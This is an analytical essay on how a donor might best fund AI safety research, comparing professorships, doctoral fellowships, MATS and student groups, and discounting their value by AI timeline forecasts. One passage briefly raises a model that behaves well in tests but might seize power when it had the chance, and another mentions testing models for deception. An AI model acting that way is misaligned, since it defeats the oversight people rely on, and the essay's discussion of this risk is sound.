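A donor with $10 million could pay for 20 doctorates at the full cost of $500,000 each. The same sum spent over ten years on a new professor, including the salary, pays for 12. If half of the graduates work on safety and half of those wouldn't have done so otherwise, the fellowships add five researchers and the professor adds three. But if only a fifth of the fellows who work on safety wouldn't have done so otherwise (*c* = 0.2), because the rest were already committed, the fellowships add two. So fellowships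 are the better choice if they can reach students who might otherwise work on something else and those students can find supervisors.

### What does MATS cost?

MATS offers much shorter research training. Fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks in Berkeley or London on a project with an experienced researcher, meeting for at least an hour a week. Those who do well can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding, and MATS says about 80 per cent of recent applicants got it.

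Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800 when he appealed for donations towards the 2026 programmes. The next cohort, which runs for 12 weeks from January 2027, will cost more. According to MATS, each fellow receives a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing, a total of $43,200. MATS also pays for housing, meals and travel, and allows fellows on technical projects up to twice as much computing.

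The average cost is higher still, because it includes offices, staff and extensions. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists about $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025, when the programme was training about 200 fellows a year, or roughly $104,000 per fellow. This estimate is probably too high, because some of the money arrived late in the year and may have paid for larger cohorts in 2026. On the other hand, mentors' employers presumably pay for most of the mentors' time, and neither estimate includes that cost.

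MATS reports that 75 per cent of people who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Kidd put the figure at 80 per cent for those who took part before 2025, and said that 10 per cent had founded safety organisations or teams. The 75 per cent figure may be lower because some recent alumni are still looking for work.

The table below shows what $10 million would buy at these prices, with *f* set to 0.5 for doctoral graduates and 0.75 for MATS fellows.

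| Use of $10 million | Cost per person trained | People trained | Counterfactual researchers, *c* = 0.5 | Counterfactual researchers, *c* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New professor, ten-year grant | $833,000 | 12 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Doctoral fellowships at full cost | $500,000 | 20 | 5 | 2 |
| Doctoral fellowships at the 2020 price | $230,000 | 43 | 11 | 4 |
| MATS at average cost | $104,000 | 96 | 36 | 14 |
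| MATS at Kidd's marginal cost | $40,800 | 245 | 92 | 37 |

Even at the higher cost, MATS seems to add twelve times as many researchers as the professor. If *c* is one half for the professor's students, it would have to be below about 4 per cent for MATS fellows before the professor added more researchers.

This comparison makes MATS look like better value than it is, because MATS doesn't train people from scratch. In the winter of 2023–24, 48 per cent of its participants were studying for a degree and another 10 per cent already had a doctorate, according to MATS. Universities had paid for much of their training, and professors had taught them. A doctoral student also does five years of research before graduating, whereas the main MATS programme lasts three months at most. At Kidd's price, a year of a fellow's time costs about $177,000, slightly more than the $167,000 for a student-year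 in the professor's lab. MATS costs less per person because each fellow's training is much shorter.

How much a short programme changes someone's career is also uncertain. MATS asked the same winter's participants what they might have done instead, allowing more than one answer. Twenty-four per cent said independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21 per cent said a job at a technology company outside alignment. Those answers cover only that winter, and someone who would have spent it at a technology company might still have moved into AI safety a year later.

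Alumni also credit MATS with advantages that help them compete for jobs. Of the 123 who answered a survey in 2025, 32 said their research or technical skills had improved, 30 said they had a stronger CV and 21 mentioned a mentor's reference, according to an unsigned analysis of MATS records. Better skills benefit the field, but a stronger CV may only mean that a MATS fellow gets a job that another safety researcher would have had. Successful alumni were more likely to answer, according to the same analysis, so we can't tell how typical these responses are.

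A few alumni also end up making AI more capable. Three early participants told MATS that they worked on AI capabilities, and two of them described jobs in pretraining at Anthropic, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. (One combined it with alignment.)

MATS could estimate *c* better by following the people it nearly accepted. According to the same unsigned analysis (MATS, 2026), about 2,200 people applied for the summer of 2026, and MATS made about 120 offers and put another 63 people on a waiting list. The people on the waiting list may be quite similar to those who got offers, because in earlier rounds scores on a standard coding test helped predict who got in but not how well mentors later rated them.

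If 75 per cent of people offered a place at MATS and 55 per cent of those on its waiting list later worked in AI safety, comparing the two groups in a single cohort would detect the difference about three times in four. The same comparison would usually miss a difference of 10 percentage points, so MATS would need to combine several cohorts to detect one that small. MATS would also have to account for people who get in from the waiting list or on a later attempt, since it encourages rejected applicants to reapply.

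### Courses, student groups and the Coefficient Giving surveys

Introductory courses and student groups mainly recruit people, who then get most of their training elsewhere. A student might join a weekly reading group or take an online course such as BlueDot's, decide that AI safety is important, and apply to MATS or a doctoral programme.

The best-known evidence for student groups comes from two surveys by Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, in 2020 and 2023. Bergal describes the respondents as people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They included employees of AI companies and research organisations as well as promising people at the start of their careers. The surveys asked them, without suggesting any answers, to name the four most important influences on their current career path. These are some of the results from 2023, when 329 people answered:

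| Influence | People who named it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25 per cent |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20 per cent |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12 per cent |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11 per cent |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 9 | 3 per cent |
| MATS | 6 | 2 per cent |
| An online course in AI safety fundamentals | 5 | 2 per cent |

Sixty per cent of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. The common answers included university institutes such as the Future of Humanity Institute, but no professor's lab. A reader might conclude that student groups matter a great deal and professors hardly at all.

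But the survey can't settle this, mainly because of who took it. The team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do capacity-building themselves. A researcher who learned about safety from a professor and had no contact with these organisations was less likely to receive the survey. Respondents also knew the survey came from the funder, which may have brought its programmes to mind. Bergal acknowledges both problems and says the team tries to correct for them when it uses the results.

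The survey's timing also puts slow routes at a disadvantage. The answers mostly reflect what happened between 2020 and 2022. Only six people named MATS, which was new then, and doctoral training takes much longer. The first students who could have applied to Berkeley because of CHAI's launch were only starting to graduate in 2022, so there were few of them to survey.

People may not know what influenced them either. A student who joins a safety group will remember the friends who ran it, but may forget the lecturer whose course made the subject seem respectable. Even an important influence may not have changed the outcome, because someone who credits a student group might have found the same ideas online a year later.

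Bergal adds stories from nine people whose work she admires, and admits that she picked them. Three give much of the credit to the AI safety community at Harvard, and none mentions a doctoral supervisor among the most important influences. Only two seem to have started a doctorate. These stories can't show what is typical, but they do show that some people now reach responsible jobs in AI safety without a doctorate.

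Student groups could be very good value even if they rarely change a career. Suppose a group costs $50,000 a year and every four years persuades one person to become a safety researcher who would never have considered it otherwise. Recruiting that person costs $200,000, and a place at MATS adds about $41,000 to $104,000. The total is less than a tenth of the $3.3 million that the professor in the table costs per counterfactual researcher. If the group persuades only one person in forty years, recruitment alone costs $2 million and most of the advantage disappears.

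### Can we compare these routes at all?

Many researchers come from several programmes, but comparing the cost per researcher assumes that each comes from only one. Adam Kaufman, one of the people in Bergal's post, joined the Harvard student group's reading programme and met the head of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, at a retreat. He then did MATS at Redwood and has worked there since. He thinks he would probably not have considered the career seriously without the group, and that he needed the internship to get the job. The group and MATS could each fairly claim to have added a researcher, but a funder who added their claims together would count him twice.

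Sam Holton made a similar point in an EA Forum discussion of training programmes. He saw MATS as the next step for many people who had attended AI Safety Camp, an earlier-stage programme, so he thought nobody could cleanly compare what the two spend per researcher. A donor can still ask which stage is short of money. Another student group adds little if MATS already has more good applicants than places, but it may be what is needed if places go unfilled.

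Some MATS alumni go on to study with professors, so for them the programme is a way into a university lab rather than a substitute for one. MATS reports that in December 2024, 22 per cent of participants in its spring 2024 extension were pursuing a doctorate, 33 per cent were doing independent research, 17 per cent hadn't found a job and only 6 per cent were working at technical safety organisations.

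University labs also supply mentors. MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29* lists 46 mentors for the winter 2026 programme. At least four of them worked or studied at CHAI, with Michael Dennis, Scott Emmons and Erik Jenner there as doctoral students and Alex Turner as a postdoc. Perez held an Open Phil fellowship, and Roger Grosse is a professor at Toronto. More of the mentors may have similar backgrounds, since MATS gave their names without their posts or degrees. Krueger and Steinhardt have also mentored for MATS.

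Other mentors trained at MATS itself. Marius Hobbhahn paused a doctorate in machine learning to take part in early 2023, then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. He told Bergal that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS." He was on the mentor list less than three years after taking part, whereas a new doctoral student needs about six years to graduate.

Neel Nanda went from an undergraduate degree to internships, including one at CHAI, and then to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He leads a group of MATS fellows and has worked with about 60 participants, according to MATS. An average computer science professor produces about eight doctoral graduates in a whole career. But 60 people for 12 weeks each, leaving out extensions, is only about 14 years of supervised research, less than three five-year doctorates. A student can learn to carry out a well-chosen project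 in 12 weeks, but learning which projects are worth choosing usually takes longer.

Short programmes can also use an existing lab. One mentor in the biosecurity part of MATS's autumn 2026 programme runs a research group and expects each fellow to work closely with one of its postdocs or doctoral students. A donor who paid for that lab would also have helped to train the fellow, though the fellow wouldn't appear in the lab's list of graduates.

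### Are supervisors or applicants scarcer?

In 2021 Gleave worried that supervision might soon stop being scarce, which would make an additional professor less valuable. Supervision now seems to be getting less scarce in short programmes.

| MATS programme | Participants | Mentors | Participants per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

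MATS can also be selective about its mentors. It says 115 people applied to be mentors for the summer of 2025. In one selection round, its advisers rated each prospective mentor out of ten. MATS generally accepted those who scored 7 or more, and added some who scored between 5 and 7 to broaden the range of research. The ratios in the table slightly overstate the change, because several mentors may now share a project.

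Applicants are plentiful too. MATS offered places to only about one in 18 in summer 2026, though the unsigned analysis of its admissions suggests that the applicant pool limits the quality of each cohort more than the selection method does. Better recruitment might therefore help more than better tests. But the 63 people on the waiting list had all impressed at least some mentors, so MATS could probably have taken more fellows with little loss of quality. At Kidd's price, places for all 63 would have cost about $2.6 million, roughly a quarter of the price of a $10 million chair.

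However, a donor who offers that $2.6 million may not increase the number of places. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures provided about 96 per cent of the cash MATS received in 2025, and Kidd himself calls the programme well funded by Coefficient Giving. If these funders respond to a new donor by giving less, the donation will mostly have saved them money. It would be sensible to ask MATS what it would do with the extra money, and to ask Coefficient Giving whether it would otherwise have paid for the same thing.

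Doctoral supervisors may still be scarce. A researcher at Anthropic can mentor somebody for a summer without changing jobs, but only a university can award a doctorate, and few mentors have a university post. The researchers who need five years of supervision are also the most likely to become professors. A donor could find out whether money or supervisors' time is scarcer for them by asking existing safety professors how many good applicants they rejected last year, and why. Fellowships are the cheaper solution if the professors ran out of money, but if they ran out of time, those students need another professor.

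## Does a professorship still pay off if AI transforms research within ten years?

Funding another professor only helps if there is still useful work for the students when they graduate. The worked example treated a year of research in 2046 as worth the same as one in 2028, which would be fair for most subjects. But in AI safety, people's research could stop mattering long before 2046, because AI systems might do it better or because companies might already have built systems so powerful that further research can't change the outcome.

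### Weighting each year's work

Suppose that each year there is a fixed chance *p* that human safety research permanently stops mattering. Work done in year *t* then has a probability of (1 − *p*)^*t* of mattering. If *p* is 10 per cent, the expected value of a year's research is 73 per cent of its full value in year 3 and 21 per cent in year 15.

We can apply this to the professor in the worked example, who now starts in January 2027 and admits two students a year from 2028. We count half of the students' research, because some of it would have happened in other labs anyway. That leaves 1 person-year of student research in 2028, 2 in 2029, and so on up to 5 a year from 2032. The counterfactual graduates start work in 2033 and contribute half a person-year that year, rising by half a person-year annually to 7 in 2046.

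| Yearly chance that human research stops mattering | Even odds that it has stopped by | Students' person-years by 2046 | Graduates' person-years by 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | 85 | 52.5 |
| 5 per cent | Mid-2040 | 47.6 | 23.9 |
| 10 per cent | Mid-2033 | 27.7 | 10.8 |
| 25 per cent | Mid-2029 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| 50 per cent | End of 2027 | 1.0 | 0.02 |

Short timelines reduce the value of the graduates' work more than the students', because the students start in year 2 and the graduates don't start until year 7. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that the work stops mattering, the students' total falls to a third of its original size and the graduates' to a fifth. At 25 per cent a year, the students' total falls to 8 per cent and the graduates' to 2 per cent, as there is only a 13 per cent chance that the work still matters by year 7.

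Extending the calculation to thirty years adds little if later work is discounted. The extra decade would add 97.5 person-years of graduates' work with no discount, but only 6.6 at 10 per cent and less than 0.1 at 25 per cent. So a donor who accepts even the 10 per cent figure should value a new professor mainly for what the students do before they graduate.

### What the forecasters expect, and when

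A professorship funded at the end of 2026 would produce its first graduates around the end of 2032 if the professor can start immediately. If the university takes a year to hire someone and the doctorates take six years, the first students would graduate at the end of 2034.

The most alarming recent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. If human safety research stops mattering then, the new professor's first students will arrive too late to contribute.

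The group changed its mind quickly. In April, Kokotajlo gave even odds that by mid-2028 a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). That milestone is easier than replacing the researchers. In August, Brendan Halstead put the chance of reaching the easier milestone by January 2030 at only 60 per cent (AI Futures Project, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Three months later, the whole group expected AI to replace the researchers in 2027.

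Its main reason was a report by METR on the AI company Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the increase to the company's use of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the group's most aggressive model, this had less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November.

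Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues also published in a hurry and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusion. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

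Other close observers are less sure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the group is moving in the right direction but too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent. Earlier in the year, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the chance that AI would do all AI research and development by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30 per cent.

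The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Broad Timelines*, argues for much wider uncertainty. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. In March 2026, his median forecast for its arrival was 2038, and his 80 per cent interval ran from three to 100 years away. He also cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, who gives a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

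| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI replaces a company's researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can do all white-collar work | 35 to 65 per cent before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | AI replaces a company's researchers | Just under 50 per cent in 2027 |
| Redwood Research | AI does all AI research and development | Just under 30 per cent by the end of 2028 |
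| Ord | Transformative AI | Median of 2038 |
| Erdil | AI can do all remote work | Median of 2045 |

These forecasts can't simply be averaged because they are for different events. For example, a company could automate its research years before the world changes much. The forecasts in the first two rows assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a site where the public predicts future events, have moved in the same direction. Ord reproduces a chart in which the average forecast fell from about fifty years until human-level AI to about five over a five-year period. He adds that the current forecast is still very spread out. A donor who endowed a chair at the start of that period, expecting fifty years of useful work, would have seen that estimate shrink by nine-tenths before the first doctoral student graduated.

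Ord puts the chance of closing within five years at about one in five. His forecast is close to the 5 per cent row of the first table, which implies a 23 per cent chance within five years and even odds by mid-2040. The AI Futures Project's forecast is closer to the 50 per cent row. The professor's graduates contribute about 24 person-years under Ord's forecast and about one week under the AI Futures Project's.

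### If AI does the research, does it do the safety research too?

These calculations all depend on whether AI takes over safety research at about the same time as it takes over the rest of AI research. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher that can advance both "deep learning and alignment" by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. By then the new professor's first two students would have been in the lab for less than three months.

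According to The Indian Express, METR found that people still control the research at Anthropic and that most of the acceleration comes from using AI models as helpers. Staff who use Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews. A team whose members feel 12 times as productive may also still spend most of its time waiting for experiments to finish.

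In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. He says that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that METR thinks development could speed up further.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues against imminent automation, using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At Google, the models succeeded 80 per cent of the time only on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes or less. At OpenAI the figure was 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted it for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks range from six to nine hours. He also found that the OpenAI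 figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

Naam and METR may both be right. An assistant that can only be trusted with 15 minutes of work can still save a researcher a lot of time, provided the researcher can tell quickly when it has failed. An 80 per cent success rate is also only one possible threshold, and a demanding one for long tasks. But Naam's evidence is a reason to doubt that companies will soon do without their researchers. As long as companies need people to divide the work into small pieces and check the results, they will need trained people.

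Results may be harder to check in safety research than in the rest of AI research. Redwood Research expects especially fast progress on software tasks whose results are easy to verify. It is easy to measure whether a program runs faster, but no benchmark shows whether a model that behaves well in every test would also behave well when it had a chance to seize power. So AI might automate the work of making models more capable well before the work of making them safe, and safety researchers would then still be needed after other AI researchers no longer were.

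One counterargument is that once AI can do all the research needed to build better AI, it may improve so fast that the extra time amounts to only a few months. That would be long enough for a company's safety team to make a big difference, but not long enough to complete a doctorate.

AI may also replace students before it replaces professors. Students write code and run experiments, the part of research that models already do best. The most senior people decide which experiments are worth running. AI researchers call this ability research taste, and according to Mowshowitz, many people now see it as the main limit on AI doing research alone. If they are right, the early student-years that looked most valuable in the first table are the easiest to replace, and a donor should pay for experienced researchers who can direct many AI assistants. But AI may soon be able to replace those researchers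 too. In August, Halstead reported preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which one of Anthropic's models matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

AI could also make each researcher more productive before it replaces any of them. If a safety researcher's output rises by 10 per cent a year and there is a 10 per cent yearly chance that human research stops mattering, the two effects nearly cancel out, and the professor's students contribute the equivalent of 75 person-years and the graduates 45. A donor can't count all of this increase as extra value, because everyone else in the field also becomes more productive, solving the easier problems sooner and leaving less for the new people to do.

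### Should a donor plan for slow progress anyway?

A donor might accept that fast progress is likely and still fund professors, reasoning that the money can do the most good if progress is slow. If progress is fast, a handful of companies make the important decisions within a year or two, and a gift to a university probably changes little. Slower progress gives a single funder time to build a field that others then join.

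Ord gave one of the earliest versions of this argument in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), which explained why some kinds of work are worth more if done early and others if done late. Research on a specific danger is usually better done late, because people working long before a problem arrives can't see which part of it will matter. Ord thought it plausible that early research of this kind had less than a tenth of the value of later research.

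According to Ord, three kinds of work are better done early. Correcting the direction of a whole effort early prevents more wasted work, training people early gives them longer to use what they learn, and people recruited early can recruit others. Recruiting early could plausibly be worth ten times as much as recruiting late. Professors train and recruit people, so this seems to support professorships.

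However, Ord was writing when a survey of experts gave a median of 2040 for roughly human-level AI. He recommended concentrating on recruiting, training and setting direction for the next decade, which ended in 2024, and on specific research after that. On that schedule, funders should now be moving money from training towards research, and shorter forecasts strengthen the case.

Ord also argued that some projects have what he called serial depth, meaning that people must complete their stages in order, so adding staff later doesn't make up for a late start. Doctoral training is like this, since ten supervisors can't train one student in six months. But Ord was least certain of this argument, and the business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years early.

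Ord's more recent argument is about planning under uncertainty. Books take about five years to have much effect, and he sees a one in five chance of transformative AI within that time, so he thinks writing one keeps 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have. He says people also dismiss other slow projects too readily, including finishing a doctorate and training students. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a podcast interview recorded in July, he says transformative AI is probably a decade away. Both the essay and the interview came before METR's report on Anthropic.

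A professorship loses more of its value than a book does, because most of its benefits come well after the first five years. In the 5 per cent row of the first table, the students' work keeps 56 per cent of its value and the graduates' work 45 per cent. Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next. That reason doesn't seem to apply to professorships, because the cost estimates in the previous section suggest that MATS added several times as many researchers for the same money, even before any discount for time.

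The argument for broad uncertainty is stronger when we calculate the averages properly. Suppose a donor thinks the yearly risk that human safety research stops mattering is equally likely to be 50 per cent or 5 per cent. This implies even odds that the research will no longer matter by late 2029. A second donor, who is sure that the yearly risk is 21 per cent, would get almost exactly the same median date.

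| | Students' person-years | Graduates' person-years |
|---|---|---|
| First donor: 5 or 50 per cent, equally likely | 24.3 | 11.9 |
| Second donor: certain of 21 per cent | 9.6 | 1.9 |

The first donor should expect about six times as much from the graduates, nearly all of it in the slow scenario. So a donor can learn very little about the value of a professorship from a median date alone. The chance that human research still matters in 2040 is much more important, and forecasters who argue about whether AI will replace researchers in 2027 or 2029 seldom discuss it.

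Professors may not be the best thing to fund even in the slow scenario, because people who train quickly also have long careers. Suppose a donor spends $10 million on MATS in 2027, and only a fifth of the fellows who stay in AI safety would have done something else without the programme. At the programme's average cost, that adds about 14 researchers. If they all stay in the field, they will work 266 person-years by the end of 2046, compared with 137.5 for the professor's students and graduates together.

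Universities train many MATS fellows before they join, so the comparison favors MATS too much. But this dependence is a reason to fund professors only if too few are available to train the people MATS needs, even if the time horizon is long.

In the EA Forum discussion of *Broad Timelines*, one commenter disputes the idea that money goes further if AI progresses slowly. The commenter gives even odds that AI will do all AI research and development within five years. They think most people should focus on fast scenarios, because the dangers are greater and it is easier to choose useful work when the world is more like today's. They also expect work aimed at fast scenarios to remain useful if progress is slow, and think the reverse is less often true.

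That last point seems right for training. A MATS fellow trained in 2027 can still work in 2046, but a professor who starts in 2027 will have no students ready to contribute that year. It is less clear that a donor's money makes more difference in a riskier world. If a company is months away from building a superhuman AI researcher, the people who can change what it does already work there or in government, and they may not be short of money.

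Ord also points out that AI safety will probably attract more people later, so extra work is worth more now. For a professor, this means *c* falls over time. Slow scenarios give a lab's graduates more time to work, but they also give other labs more time to open and train the same people.

### What would a negotiated slowdown change?

Governments and companies could also give the students more time by slowing AI development. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express. ETV Bharat reports that the Trump administration has encouraged the companies to regulate themselves.

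A pause of a few months would make no difference to a doctoral student. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have proposed a much longer delay, called Plan A, in which global rules would push superintelligence back from 2030 to 2040, according to Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*. Ord says in the podcast interview that a treaty on superintelligence between the United States and China is possible.

Suppose human safety research stops mattering at the end of 2029 without an agreement, and at the end of 2039 with one. The professor who starts in 2027 then adds 3 person-years without the agreement and 64 with it (50 from students and 14 from graduates). Even a 5 per cent chance of an agreement raises the expected total from 3 to about 6, and a 20 per cent chance raises it to about 15.

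The research might also be worth more during a slowdown, because the slowdown would be meant to give safety researchers time to find solutions. Governments would also need independent experts, such as university researchers, to check that companies were keeping to the agreement. These are good reasons to have more professors if there is an agreement, but the American president's opposition makes a ten-year agreement hard to imagine before he leaves office.

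A donor who is counting on an agreement should also consider paying people to work towards it. Suppose 1,000 people (an invented number) would do safety research during the ten extra years. Raising the chance of an agreement by one percentage point would then add 100 person-years on average, more than the professor contributes even if the agreement is certain. Nobody knows whether $10 million could raise the chance by that much, or at all. A commenter in the EA Forum discussion similarly complains that there is too much work on solving alignment and not enough on gaining time to solve it.

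### Faster ways to fund university research

A donor who wants results before 2030 can still use universities, because most of the delay comes from creating a post and training people from scratch. The donor can fund a second group of students under an existing professor, help current students switch to safety, pay for postdocs, or compensate a university for reducing professors' teaching so that they have more time for research.

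The table shows how much research $1 million buys under each option. It uses the earlier guesses of $100,000 a year for a student and $250,000 for a professor, plus a new guess of $150,000 for a postdoc. The totals include work that would have happened without the funding.

| What $1 million buys | Years of work | Person-years, no discount | At 10 per cent | At 25 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
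| Students of a new professor, including the professor's salary | 2028–2037 | 6 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Two new students of an existing professor | 2028–2032 | 10 | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Five existing students who switch to safety | 2027–2028 | 10 | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| Postdocs | 2027–2028 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| Professors' own time | 2027–2028 | 4 | 3.4 | 2.6 |

At 25 per cent, existing students who switch contribute about five times as much per dollar as a new professor's students, partly because this option avoids paying a salary and partly because it starts at once. The first row leaves out the new professor's own research, but that would add at most one person-year per $1 million before any discount.

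The switch also scores well on *c*. Students who would otherwise have stayed on another topic add to the supply of safety researchers from the day they switch, whereas many applicants to a new safety lab are already committed to the field. Such students are hard to find, because someone halfway through a thesis on computer vision can't always turn it into a thesis on alignment, and the supervisor has to agree and know enough to help. Some will also switch back when the money runs out.

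Postdocs cost more per year than students, but they need less supervision and can help supervise students. A professor can often hire one within months, without waiting for the yearly admissions round. But many people who apply for a safety postdoc would otherwise have taken another safety job, so a donor should look for applicants with useful skills from other fields. A two-year contract is long enough to finish a project without promising anyone a career that may not exist in 2032.

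Buying out teaching looks like the worst value of the four faster options if we count only the professor's own hours, but it may be the best if those hours change what a whole lab works on. Suppose $50,000 buys a fifth of a professor's year, and the professor uses it to learn enough about safety to redirect two students whose costs another grant already covers. The donor gets 2.2 person-years of safety work for about $23,000 each. The grant to Anqi Liu at Johns Hopkins was an attempt at something like this. A buyout also does some harm if the professor gives up a course that drew students into the field.

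None of these options adds a permanent supervisor, which a field needs if AI progress is slow. A donor could therefore spend the first year's money on students and postdocs, then decide at the end of 2027 whether to create a professorship. By that point the donor would know whether the AI Futures Project was right about 2027. If human research still matters throughout, starting the professorship a year later would lose 12 of the 137.5 person-years expected by 2046, or about 9 per cent.

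Keeping the money in the bank for that year would be a mistake, because money left over after human research stops mattering can't fund useful human research. An endowment carries the same risk for far longer, since a fund that pays out 4.5 per cent a year will have spent only 13.5 per cent of the original gift by the end of 2029. A university that wants the post can advertise and interview candidates during 2027, so that the professor can start in January 2028 if the donor goes ahead.
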